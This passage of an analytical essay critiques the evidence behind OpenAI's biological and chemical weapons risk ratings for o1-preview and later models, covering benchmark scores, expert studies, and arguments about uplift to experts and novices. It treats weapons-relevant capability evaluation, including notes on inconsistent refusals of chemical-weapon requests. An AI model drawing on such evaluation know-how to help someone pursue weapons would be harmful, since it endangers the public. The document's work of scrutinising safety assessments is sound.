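Experts would find it easier than anyone else to turn a plan into a weapon, because they already have the practical skills that a written answer can't supply. The same test results would be much weaker evidence that the models could help a first-year student do so.

The comparisons also make GPT-4o's Low rating harder to explain. Its answers were level with some of the best expert answers on accuracy and ahead of them on understanding. OpenAI could have defended the difference in ratings by pointing out that an answer adds to what an expert can do only if it is better than her own. On that view, a win rate of 50% would be the natural boundary between Low and Medium for experts. GPT-4o was close to that boundary, with 51.5% for accuracy, and both o1 models were well above it.

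But this defence works only for an expert who could have written one of the three best answers. A more ordinary expert would presumably have gained something from GPT-4o too. OpenAI never made this argument, so the comparisons cast doubt on GPT-4o's Low rating at least as much as they support o1-preview's Medium. Righetti, whose criticism was about novices, took OpenAI's finding about experts as given. Accepting that finding seems right as a judgement about the rating, though the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests.

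### Why OpenAI called the risk limited

The framework gave expertise and "reputation" as its two reasons for considering the risk from experts limited. OpenAI repeated only expertise in its September system card. It left out reputation again in December, without explaining why. It may have just been shortening the sentence.

Expertise is a reason to think the model adds little, because an expert could have managed without it. An expert with a reputation also has a career to lose and colleagues who know who she is, which is presumably a reason to think she won't try. If she has no reputation to protect, OpenAI's reassurance depends entirely on how little the model adds.

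The system card treats experts' existing knowledge as a reason for less concern, which is awkward in a document that reports how much the model adds. If that knowledge made the model's help redundant, the model would be rated Low. The fact that experts already know the answers also becomes less reassuring as the models get better at answering the same questions. Expertise also makes a person with a plan more dangerous, because she is better able to carry it out.

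Reputation was not a very strong reason. The FBI concluded that a senior microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before he could be tried. One case doesn't show that experts are likely to become attackers, and very few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack. That small number would have been a better argument than either of the reasons OpenAI gave, but OpenAI didn't use it.

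OpenAI remained concerned about help to experts as its models became more capable. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* named help to highly skilled actors as a danger, alongside help to people with minimal expertise. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, described the same two risks for the later ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI treated that system as having High capability in biology, and one of the two main forms of misuse it identified was still experts creating, modifying and deploying known biological threats more easily.

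## Tests of laboratory knowledge and computer tools

An expert with a good written plan still has to make it work in a laboratory, where procedures often fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. OpenAI tested the o1 models on some of the knowledge this requires with three sets of multiple-choice questions, and also gave them a few of a laboratory assistant's computer tasks. The models worked alone. o1-preview clearly beat GPT-4o on one set of questions and scored about the same on the other two. Its results on the computer tasks ranged from perfect to zero, depending on the set-up.

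OpenAI used two of the question sets as an "early indicator" while it developed full laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It also ran several sets of general science questions but left the scores out of the system card.

### The multiple-choice questions

Two of the sets came from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each based on a published laboratory procedure altered to include a serious mistake. Each question describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. Cloning Scenarios has 33 questions about molecular cloning, the routine work of cutting and joining pieces of DNA and copying them in cells.

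OpenAI wrote the third set of questions with Gryphon Scientific. The set covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at all five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI meant the questions to be obscure to outsiders. A person would need to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors to answer some of them, and would need to have tried the procedure to answer others.

Each model attempted every question 32 times, and OpenAI marked only its most common answer, a method called consensus@32. This removes occasional errors, but it can make a model look more reliable than it is for someone who asks once. For example, if a model answers a four-option question correctly half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the three wrong options, its most common answer over 32 attempts would be right more than 95% of the time.

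These are the scores from OpenAI's charts, with the number of right answers in brackets where the card gives the number of questions:

| Version | ProtocolQA | Cloning Scenarios | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% (62) | 39.4% (13) | 66.7% |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 63.9% (69) | 39.4% (13) | 70.0% |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 67.6% (73) | 39.4% (13) | 66.7% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 74.5% (80.5) | 39.4% (13) | 69.1% |
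| o1-preview, post-mitigation | 73.1% (79) | 36.4% (12) | 66.7% |

The half question is not a misprint, since 80 right answers would give 74.1% and 81 would give 75.0%. OpenAI may have given half a mark when two answers tied for most common.

On ProtocolQA, o1-preview got about 18 more questions right than GPT-4o. If the two models were equally good at such questions, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred. Troubleshooting also seems likely to benefit from long reasoning, because a model can work out what a mistake in each step would do and compare that with the failed result.

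Scores on Cloning Scenarios did not improve. Every version scored 39.4% except the post-mitigation o1-preview, which scored 36.4%, a difference of one question. But a set of 33 questions can easily miss a real improvement, since a model that gets 13 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The questions may also have tested something that reasoning doesn't help with much. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, notes that many of the cloning questions are easier with specialised software, and OpenAI doesn't mention giving the models any.

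### A lead of one or two questions

OpenAI described the pre-mitigation o1-preview and o1-mini as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o" on tacit knowledge. The lead was 2.4 percentage points for o1-preview and 3.3 for the pre-mitigation o1-mini. OpenAI did not give the number of questions in 2024, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists 60. If the set was the same size in 2024, o1-preview's lead was one or two questions and o1-mini's was two.

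In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on its tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set, a tenth of a point below o1-preview's later score. By September GPT-4o's score had fallen to 66.7%, a drop almost as large as o1-preview's lead over it. The two GPT-4o scores aren't strictly comparable, because the August figure was consensus@10, based on ten attempts at each question instead of 32. Still, extra attempts should make a model's most common answer steadier, and there is no obvious reason why they would make it worse. The drop was probably noise, or the result of some change to the model or the questions.

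After mitigations, both o1 models scored the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI's sentence is therefore wrong about o1-mini as written, because in the card, "o1-mini" without a label means the post-mitigation version. OpenAI presumably meant the pre-mitigation version.

Tacit knowledge is one of the framework's examples of Medium-level help, but the results on the tacit knowledge test gave almost no reason to rate o1-preview above GPT-4o. Of the three question sets, only ProtocolQA supports rating the two models differently.

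### The version that OpenAI released

The post-mitigation o1-preview in these tests was a "near-final" version. OpenAI reported that the final version scored 81% on ProtocolQA, up from 73.1%, which is 87 or 88 correct answers instead of 79.

The final version, which was released to the public, also beat the pre-mitigation model's 74.5%, even though the pre-mitigation model was supposed to show the worst case. Some of the gap could be luck, since it is only about seven questions. But OpenAI called the improvement over the near-final version "nontrivial", and it found another in cybersecurity, where the success rate on high-school-level hacking challenges rose from 26.7% to 43.0%.

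ProtocolQA is the only biological test for which the September card gives the final version's score. OpenAI said it had noted improvements "where appropriate", so the other tests may have shown none, but it did not say whether it had repeated them all.

In December, OpenAI said the o1-preview results in its new card were for the final version. The next set of tests must be an exception, because o1-preview's figures for them are identical in the September and December cards.

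### Chores at a computer

OpenAI gave the models three tasks: using a program that predicts protein structures, finding a genetic sequence in a public database, and ordering DNA from a supplier. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that turns the text into commands or clicks and returns the results to the model. OpenAI used several scaffolds of its own and one, made by the testing company Ranger, that let the models use a web browser.

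OpenAI reported these successes out of ten attempts:

| Model and set-up | Protein structure | Sequence search | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Ranger browser | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, Ranger browser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| o1-preview, post-mitigation, Ranger browser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation, Ranger browser | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| o1-preview, post-mitigation | 0 | 10 | 0 |
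| o1-preview, pre-mitigation, and both versions of o1-mini | none | none | none |

OpenAI labels the columns "pass@10", which normally means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For a single task, that figure could only be 0% or 100%, so the 10% and 20% entries must be ordinary success rates, as OpenAI describes them in the text of the card.

OpenAI concluded that models "cannot yet automate biological agentic tasks". That is a fair summary, since 20 of the 27 combinations of version and task produced no successes. However, the pattern of results is strange. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model, did best overall. The post-mitigation o1-preview found the sequence every time, while the pre-mitigation version never did. o1-mini placed the DNA order every time with one scaffold and never with the other.

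The difference between ten out of ten and none out of ten probably comes from how well each version worked with its scaffold. It is too large to be luck, and biological knowledge can't explain it because these were versions of the same models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, similarly found that both o1 models seemed to struggle with tools in basic scaffolds on its own, non-biological tasks. It judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. A failure in this table is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't do the task with better software around it.

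The December results also support this. The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of the full o1 model both found the sequence in 83% of attempts, so being pre-mitigation doesn't in itself prevent a model from doing the task. OpenAI again labelled the table as ten attempts, but 83% isn't possible with ten. Five successes in six attempts would fit. OpenAI repeated its conclusion from September.

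These tasks provide little evidence about whether o1-preview deserved a Medium rating. An expert can search a database or fill in an order form herself, so a model that does it for her saves a few minutes. The tasks are mainly relevant to full automation, which belongs to the Critical level, and the models were very far from that.

Later models did better but still scored low on some tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests. It generally did much better than experienced people on SecureBio's agent tests, but it scored only 0.15 out of 1 on a test of automating a standard DNA-assembly job with a laboratory robot. People also scored low on that test, at 0.22.

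### Human scores, three months later

The September scores have no human comparison, so a reader can't tell whether 74.5% on ProtocolQA is good. OpenAI added human scores in December, when it tested the full version of o1.

OpenAI also made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer choices, so the models had to write a short answer to each of the 108 questions. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. The median scientist scored 42%, and the scientists' consensus answers scored 57%. All the models scored below 42%. o1-preview and the post-mitigation o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points.

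o1-preview had scored 81% on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, so it lost about half of its score or more when it had to think of the answer itself. Some of that may come from the scoring, because 32 written answers are hard to combine into a single most common one. But its lead over GPT-4o also shrank, from about 24 points to 8. A good part of the improvement on the September test seems to have been in choosing among fixes that someone else had thought of.

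The o1 models did better on BioLP-Bench, a published test in a similar format. o1-preview scored 36%, the best of OpenAI's models and slightly below the published expert average of 38.4%. The full o1 scored 33–34%, and GPT-4o about 20%. On both tests o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4o and a little lower than a typical expert, but on BioLP-Bench it was much closer to the expert than to GPT-4o.

OpenAI also used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, some with images. The full o1 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version, 18 points more than GPT-4o. The card doesn't include a human score for this version. The result also does not directly measure o1-preview, which couldn't take images as input.

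OpenAI now had two expert baselines for the questions about tacit knowledge in weapons work, a median score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. Every model scored above the median but not above the consensus. GPT-4o, which was rated Low for biological threats, was therefore among the models that outscored the typical expert.

The comparison with the median expert is a bit unfair to the experts. Each would have faced many questions outside her own field. If OpenAI used the same method as in September, the models also benefited from consensus scoring, while the median expert answered alone. Comparing the models with the experts' consensus instead favors the experts, because 32 answers from one model share the same gaps in knowledge, while people in a group can fill in each other's. A fair comparison would lie somewhere between the two.

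Finally, Gryphon Scientific collected 50 open-ended questions from virologists and molecular biologists about problems they had solved in their careers, choosing ones that weren't widely known. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. OpenAI gave this test less weight because it marked the answers against an ideal one. The card also mentions no human baseline. Still, the test is better evidence of the o1 models' improvement on tacit knowledge than the September multiple-choice test. OpenAI's "non-trivially" may have been true, though its evidence in September didn't show it.

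### Recognising a fix and finding one

Test designers like multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark and leave little room for dispute. Laurent and colleagues counted the format among the concessions LAB-Bench had made to ease grading. Its weakness is that the right answer always appears among the options, whereas a scientist whose experiment has failed has no list of possible causes that is certain to include the real one.

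A model can also gain points on a multiple-choice test through partial knowledge and guessing. If it knew 56% of the answers to a four-choice test and guessed the rest, it would score 67% on average. It could often do better than random guessing by ruling out choices that make no sense.

People seldom write tacit knowledge down, but a multiple-choice question about it includes the correct answer, so a model can pass by recognising a plausible statement that it couldn't have produced unprompted. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that the model could supply the missing detail to someone who didn't know to ask about it. A low score would be more informative, because a model that can't recognise the right answer probably can't produce it either.

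Open-ended questions are closer to what a person with a failed experiment would ask, but they are harder to mark because a sensible answer may differ from the one the question's author had in mind. The scientists' consensus score of 57% on ProtocolQA may reflect this. The procedures were common and OpenAI called the planted errors "egregious", so it is surprising that 19 experienced people, with their answers pooled, missed 43% of them.

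In both formats, the question writer has already noticed what went wrong, decided which observations matter and put them into words. Someone working in a lab may not realise that anything is wrong until much later, and may leave out the detail that would explain it. The virology questions with images reduce this difference slightly, because the model has to interpret the images itself. But neither format can test whether a person could carry out the fix, and OpenAI's claim about non-experts depends on that skill.

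These limits matter less for experts, who can describe a failure properly and already know how to handle the equipment. A model that finds the likely cause of a failed step could save an expert weeks. The troubleshooting scores therefore give the Medium rating some support. This support is independent of the long written questions, because the scores come from different questions, most of which have definite right answers.

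### The same tests two years later

OpenAI later relied on these tests much more than it had in September 2024. In 2026, it said that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is probably one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known threat. Its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used four automated tests for the High level, all about troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. These four tests did not include the long written questions on which OpenAI had based much of o1-preview's rating.

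Astra refused many of the questions. OpenAI therefore published two scores, one as marked and one that counts every refusal as a right answer, which gives an upper bound:

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Score as marked | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
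| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology scores can't be compared with the full o1's 59% because SecureBio later changed the test's format. A model must now pick every true statement and no false ones, which is much harder. The 36 virologists who took the new version averaged 22.1%, so Astra's score is about two and a half times theirs.

On tacit knowledge, Astra's score as marked is lower than o1-preview's 69.1% from two years earlier, almost certainly because Astra refused some questions. Astra's two percentages fit 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. On those counts, Astra got 86% right among the questions it answered, well above o1-preview. OpenAI thinks the test may be saturated, with models now scoring too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and is considering retiring it.

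OpenAI made TroubleshootingBench to address a weakness in ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures. A model may have been trained on the original procedure and can then find the mistake by comparing the two versions. For the new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, with three questions about each. Astra scored 12 points higher than the 80th-percentile expert, even without an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thinks this test may be close to saturation too.

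The open-ended ProtocolQA looks like an exception. Astra's 41.4% is still below the median scientist's 42%, two years after o1-preview fell short of the same mark. (OpenAI has been inconsistent about the higher baseline. It gave the scientists' consensus as 57% in December 2024 and as 54% in the GPT-5 card, and in 2026 it described 54% as the 80th percentile.) Ambiguous questions or strict marking seem a better explanation than a lack of ability, because it would be odd if a model could diagnose subtle mistakes in unpublished procedures better than most experts but not glaring ones in well-known procedures. To guard against this in the successor to ProtocolQA, Laurent and colleagues had experts introduce mistakes that would cause an unambiguous failure, and told models to name only one error because models tend to suggest several changes at once.

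On the Cloning Scenarios questions, by contrast, Laurent and colleagues reported that models have overtaken people, although they warned that the human comparison has its own problems. Earlier, o1-preview had scored 12 or 13 out of 33. Each question covered only a narrow part of a cloning project. The replacement, a set of 14 tasks, requires the model to design the whole procedure, which software then checks.

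*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of the same kind. In 50 of its 65 tasks, the model gets a list of starting materials and has to write a complete procedure for making a given piece of DNA. A simulator runs the procedure, and the model passes only if the right product comes out. GPT-6 Astra passed 27.0% of the time on these tasks and 30.6% of the time overall. The seven other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2% overall.

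Many of the failed procedures were mostly right. Models could usually make each change to the DNA correctly, but they chose parts that didn't work together or left out a preparation step. A model that gets each step right 88% of the time will complete a ten-step procedure correctly only 28% of the time. It could do very well on questions about single steps, like those OpenAI used in 2024, and still fail at most complete procedures.

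Astra did much better with repeated attempts, producing at least one working procedure for 36 of the 50 tasks when given ten tries at each. Finding out which of the ten work takes almost no effort in a simulator, but in a laboratory, as Sivakumar and colleagues noted, mistakes often surface only after days or weeks. An expert who can spot the bad procedures by reading them would therefore get much more out of the ten answers than someone who has to try them all.

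## What was tested on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The tests behind o1-preview's Medium rating were almost all in biology, but the rating also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI headed that part of its September 2024 system card "Biological Threat Creation". It published no chemistry scores there and mentioned no radiological or nuclear tests. It did more in December for the full version of o1:

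| Weapon type | Evidence for o1-preview, September 2024 | Evidence added for o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Written answers, laboratory questions, computer tasks | Harder laboratory questions; expert ratings of conversations |
| Chemical | Unpublished background tests; outside scientists' observations | Expert ratings, pooled with biology |
| Radiological | None reported | Expert ratings and multiple-choice questions, pooled with nuclear |
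| Nuclear | None reported | Expert ratings and multiple-choice questions, pooled with radiological |

Earlier testing of GPT-4 had covered more kinds of weapon. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI wrote that before GPT-4's release, outside testers had checked whether it could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Chemistry in September

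OpenAI ran two chemistry tests that it called "contextual". One was the chemistry part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge, and the other was about the structures of organic molecules. In an appendix, OpenAI defined contextual evaluations as those that "do not inform risk levels". If that definition applied here, the chemistry scores could not have affected the rating.

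This gap is strange because, on academic questions, o1-preview improved on GPT-4o much more in chemistry than in biology, which was a reason to test chemistry more thoroughly. OpenAI also acknowledged that its tests of how often the models made things up did not cover chemistry.

The card's only chemistry findings came from outside scientists who tried the model on a range of scientific tasks. OpenAI published their observations in a short table, without scores or the number of attempts. The scientists found that the model could write plausible chemistry procedures but gave "very misleading safety information", leaving out toxic by-products and explosion hazards. It also refused inconsistently when asked for help making chemical weapons.

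The missing warnings would matter most to a beginner, who might get hurt carrying out the procedure. An experienced chemist would already know many of the hazards and could still use the rest of the answer. Since the Medium level concerns help to experts, bad safety advice is a weak reason to rate a model below it.

The inconsistent refusals may have been less of a problem by launch, because the outside testers used several versions of the models at different stages of safety training. OpenAI's only reason for saying that the refusals posed no significant risk was that the model was "not capable of synthesis planning", or working out how to make a compound. But no row in the published table describes a test of synthesis planning. OpenAI attributed the inability to "the above issues", yet the only row above that entry is a favorable assessment of the model's biology procedures. Perhaps OpenAI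 reordered the table or cut a row. The claim may be true, but readers can't check it.

It also leaves open what the model could do with better software. The table cites ChemCrow, which connects a language model to chemistry tools, as evidence that GPT-4 could already use such tools to carry out synthesis plans. It adds that dangerous tasks need further work.

### Whether biology could stand in for the rest

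If biological weapons have the lowest barriers to entry, as OpenAI held, then biological tests can support conclusions about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because a model that can't help a student overcome the lowest barriers won't help her overcome higher ones. This argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, which require material and equipment that hardly anyone can obtain.

OpenAI's argument is less persuasive for chemical weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons without success before its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed more than a dozen people. The framework's definitions of Medium and High also don't set a minimum size for the threat. This weakens the reply OpenAI could make that it was talking about catastrophes, and that a chemical attack needs a great deal of material to kill thousands, while a contagious disease spreads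 by itself.

OpenAI seems to have reconsidered the wording. In December, it reused the sentence about the lowest barriers to entry but applied it to chemical and biological threats together.

### The Signature Science study

In December, OpenAI also changed the section's heading to "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation". Only one of the ten evaluations listed under it included chemistry. For it, OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences. They designed scenarios to test whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create novel chemical or biological threats, and rated the results against the framework's four levels.

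The experts rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. They found that the model was good at pulling together published research on novel threats but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing feasible ones.

OpenAI's September summary did not cover novel threats, one of the grounds for a High rating. The December result is some evidence that o1 was below High on those grounds. It probably applies to o1-preview too, since the two models scored similarly on most of the biological tests.

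The 22 Medium ratings are harder to understand, because Medium covers known threats and these scenarios were about novel ones. A model that adds nothing significant to existing resources seems to fit the Low rating. The experts may have used Medium for conversations that were useful but fell short of a workable new design, which is sensible but isn't in the definition.

OpenAI didn't say how many experts took part or how many of the scenarios were chemical. If most were biological, the study provides little evidence about chemistry. The December card contains no other chemistry results.

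### The radiological and nuclear study

OpenAI described its study of radiological and nuclear weapons in more detail. A senior member of its national security team found nine specialists, whom the company screened for relevant experience in industry and government. OpenAI trained them on the four risk levels and gave them a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood the levels. The specialists then held open-ended conversations with pre-mitigation o1 to see whether it could help create a weapon, and rated each conversation.

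If a specialist rated a conversation High or above, OpenAI sent it to additional experts. They reviewed four of the 42 conversations and lowered all four to Medium or Low. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium.

The review was sensible but one-sided. It could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low, because OpenAI described no second look at conversations first rated Low or Medium. The four reversals also show that trained specialists could disagree by at least one full level about the same conversation, so a second review might have changed some of the Low ratings too.

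OpenAI also tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the post-mitigation o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and the post-mitigation o1 scored 70%. OpenAI gave no human scores for either set, so it is hard to judge how good 70% is.

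These results are also the first published evidence about o1-preview in this area. On the 87 questions testing radiological and nuclear knowledge, OpenAI saw a "significant improvement" from GPT-4o to o1-preview and little change after that. OpenAI reported this three months after it released o1-preview.

OpenAI rated post-mitigation o1 Low for radiological and nuclear weapons after finding that it refused all the prompts behind the Medium and High ratings. Those prompts came from at most 14 conversations. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone tried rewording them, as a determined user would.

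OpenAI had been stricter about biology, where it gave the models no credit for refusing some of the questions. The difference may be because refusing every question is better than refusing only some. But the two ratings aren't comparable, because only the Low rating accounts for the safeguards. OpenAI published no pre-mitigation level for radiological and nuclear weapons. It would presumably have been Medium, since ten conversations were rated Medium.

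### No classified information

OpenAI used no classified US information in these tests. It said this limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need help from the US Department of Energy.

The limit affects the marking as well as the questions. If a model worked out something secret about weapon design, a specialist who had never held a clearance might not recognise that it was right, and one who had might not be allowed to say so. The study is therefore weakest on the information that would matter most. However, a state or terrorist group trying to build a nuclear bomb would still need the material for it, which a chatbot cannot supply.

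That second point doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They don't require a working nuclear bomb design or the special material for one, so the secrecy of designs and the scarcity of that material offer less protection. OpenAI did not say how many of the 42 conversations were about radiological weapons, and its Low rating covers both nuclear and radiological weapons.

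### What a rated conversation can establish

Unlike a fixed test, an expert talking with a model can ask follow-up questions, press it on a vague step and notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Experts can also judge proposals that have no answer key, so these conversations are one of the few practical ways to study novel threats. If several experts agree that a model gave High-level help in even one conversation, that is strong evidence of a dangerous capability.

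A lack of High ratings is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. A model that would give High-level help in 5% of the scenarios experts might think up would still have about a 17% chance of receiving no High ratings in 34 randomly chosen ones. The experts were deliberately looking for dangerous help rather than choosing scenarios at random, which makes the absence of High ratings more reassuring, but they could test only the scenarios they thought of.

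The ratings also can't measure uplift directly, because there was no comparison group working without the model. An expert who says the model added little to existing resources is estimating what someone could have found without it, and someone with long experience in a field may misjudge how long that would take a newcomer. Nobody built the proposed weapons, so the experts' judgments about whether the designs were feasible are informed opinions.

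The scale also does not match what was rated. Its four levels describe what a person becomes able to do with a model's help, which could take months of work and hundreds of questions. A model might deserve a Low rating in every separate conversation and still make the whole project a good deal easier. OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that people can measurably grade only some kinds of task.

The ratings still have some value. For nuclear weapons in particular, it is hard to think of a better test that a private company could legally run. But the ratings are stronger evidence that OpenAI's experts tried and failed to find the capability they were testing for than that the model lacks it.

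### One level for four kinds of weapon

A Medium rating means that a model reaches the threshold for Medium but not the one for High. The framework's definition of Medium requires help with "a known CBRN threat", so help with one kind of weapon is enough to reach Medium. OpenAI's biological evidence could therefore justify rating o1-preview at least Medium for CBRN without any chemical, radiological or nuclear tests.

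The second claim covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that enabled a chemistry student to make a chemical weapon would be rated High for CBRN regardless of its biology results. In September 2024, OpenAI had only biological tests, some remarks about chemistry, and its assumptions about what these didn't cover. Those assumptions were good for nuclear weapons but weaker for chemical and radiological weapons.

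In the mock scorecard of its 2023 framework, OpenAI imagined broader testing, with invented results for biologists that also held for chemistry, nuclear and radiological specialists and students. OpenAI said that it chose its categories partly to keep the list compact, and that it kept them separate because capabilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate. The uneven gains of o1-preview in chemistry and biology suggest that the same is true within CBRN.

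A single level works fairly well as a warning, because a serious finding about any one type of weapon raises it, but it describes a model's abilities poorly. Someone who reads "Medium for CBRN" can't tell whether OpenAI tested the model on nuclear weapons and found little, or didn't test it on them. OpenAI nearly solved this in December by giving radiological and nuclear weapons their own section and rating, but it kept the single CBRN level in its overall result. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for a model released in January 2025, again gives one Medium rating for all four types of weapon.

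OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the group. It tracks biological and chemical capability as one category and moves nuclear and radiological capability to a list of areas for further research. OpenAI gave two reasons, both about nuclear weapons: nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and the physical barriers are high. It called radiological risks "related but distinct" and said it would prioritize research on nuclear risks, which it expected to be much more severe.

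OpenAI later made its September 2024 approach to the joint category official. It said it would build safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but would prioritize biological tests and use them as the indicators for the whole category. It had previously justified this focus by saying that biological threats were easier to create, but now said that they could be more severe. Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't make a model's biology scores a measure of what it can do in chemistry.

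OpenAI has continued to group chemical and biological risk together. The *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the company treated that product as High for "Biological and Chemical", but the reasoning covers only whether it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In this case the grouping made OpenAI more careful about chemistry than its evidence required. It would be dangerous if a model were much better at chemistry than at biology and its biological test results raised no concern.

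xAI has been clearer than OpenAI about which weapons its results cover, though it tested less than OpenAI did for o1. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives separate findings for biology, where the model scored well above human experts, and chemistry, where xAI called its abilities strong. The card also states that xAI does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities.

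## Whether the models could help non-experts

OpenAI kept o1-preview below High partly because it concluded that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". It had not tested this on any non-experts. It justified the conclusion in a single sentence of the September 2024 system card, on the grounds that the work takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. In 2025 researchers gave newer models to people with little or no laboratory experience and counted how many succeeded, which makes it possible to check both OpenAI's conclusion and its reasoning.

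### The argument

OpenAI's sentence needs three premises, and OpenAI left the middle one unstated:

- creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skill
- non-experts do not have that skill
- the models cannot replace it

In July 2024, when it announced a joint study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI (2024) pointed out that someone may know which measurement an experiment needs, and even be able to write out the steps, but find performing it on real samples much harder. The laboratory skill required must vary a good deal from one threat to another, though, and OpenAI's statement does not distinguish between them.

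Whether non-experts lack the skill depends on whether graduate students count as non-experts. The framework's definition of High also sets no time limit, so it would seem to cover a student who can't do the work in September but learns to by the following summer because of a model.

Taken literally, OpenAI's claim that models cannot replace hands-on skill is true, but models might still help a non-expert acquire that skill, as a driving instructor helps a pupil learn faster. OpenAI's conclusion follows only if the models can't do this either, and OpenAI offered no evidence about that in the system card. Two months earlier, in its July announcement, it had treated the question as open. It suggested that GPT-4o's ability to take in speech and images could speed up learning, because someone who didn't know the equipment could point a camera at it and ask questions. The Los Alamos study was supposed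 to measure how far models could "upskill" both professionals and novices.

OpenAI could have made a better argument, based on the model itself. o1-preview couldn't accept images, so in one respect it was worse at coaching someone through laboratory work than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. That wouldn't have settled the matter.

### Enabling someone and helping them

OpenAI chose the word "enable", which also appears in the framework's definition of High. Saying that a model does not enable non-experts is different from saying that it gives them no meaningful uplift. Suppose that one novice in a thousand would succeed at some project with the internet alone, and ten in a thousand with a model. The model would make success ten times as common, but it would still be natural to say that it does not enable novices, because almost all of them would fail.

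The framework doesn't specify how many novices must succeed for a model to be rated High. It refers to help that enables "anyone with basic training". If "anyone" means nearly everyone with that training, a model could greatly increase the number of successful novices and still be rated below High. If it means some people with that training who could succeed only with the model, a small improvement would be enough. OpenAI did not say which reading it used.

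OpenAI's card comes closest to measuring uplift for non-experts in a separate exercise on planning real-world attacks. People with expertise in international security wrote prompts and assessed whether the answers would help lone actors, groups or states. OpenAI reported that the models either refused the most serious prompts or answered them too poorly to indicate an uplift. The exercise covered amateurs, but specialists judged the answers and no novices tried to use them. Part of the result also comes from refusals, which a pre-mitigation model would not have made.

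A remark in the card's appendix weighs against OpenAI's conclusion about non-experts. The outside scientists who tried o1-preview on ordinary research tasks found it significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological procedures that were "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". OpenAI did not discuss this remark alongside its conclusion.

The two statements don't contradict each other. A beginner with instructions she can follow has overcome one obstacle but still has to do the work by hand. The remark is evidence that o1-preview gave non-experts some help, and it came from people with no stake in the rating. It is weak evidence, since specialists can easily misjudge what a beginner will find clear, and too much detail can be a problem. Novices at Los Alamos later complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed down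 their experiments. The scientists who made the remark also found that o1-preview failed at basic steps in designing pieces of DNA when it had no outside tools.

### What a test must do to rule out a danger

A month after the release, Luca Righetti examined OpenAI's claim in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI had launched the model before finishing its laboratory study, so Righetti asked whether the three multiple-choice tests in the card could substitute for it. He argued that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails the test. For example, someone who can't add can't do your accounts. But you learn very little about whether he can do them if he passes an addition test, or if he fails an exam in actuarial science, which is harder than accounting.

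OpenAI had published no human scores, so Righetti took what he could from FutureHouse, which wrote two of the tests. (He disclosed that his employer had funded both.)

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Does it rule out help to novices? |
|---|---|---|---|
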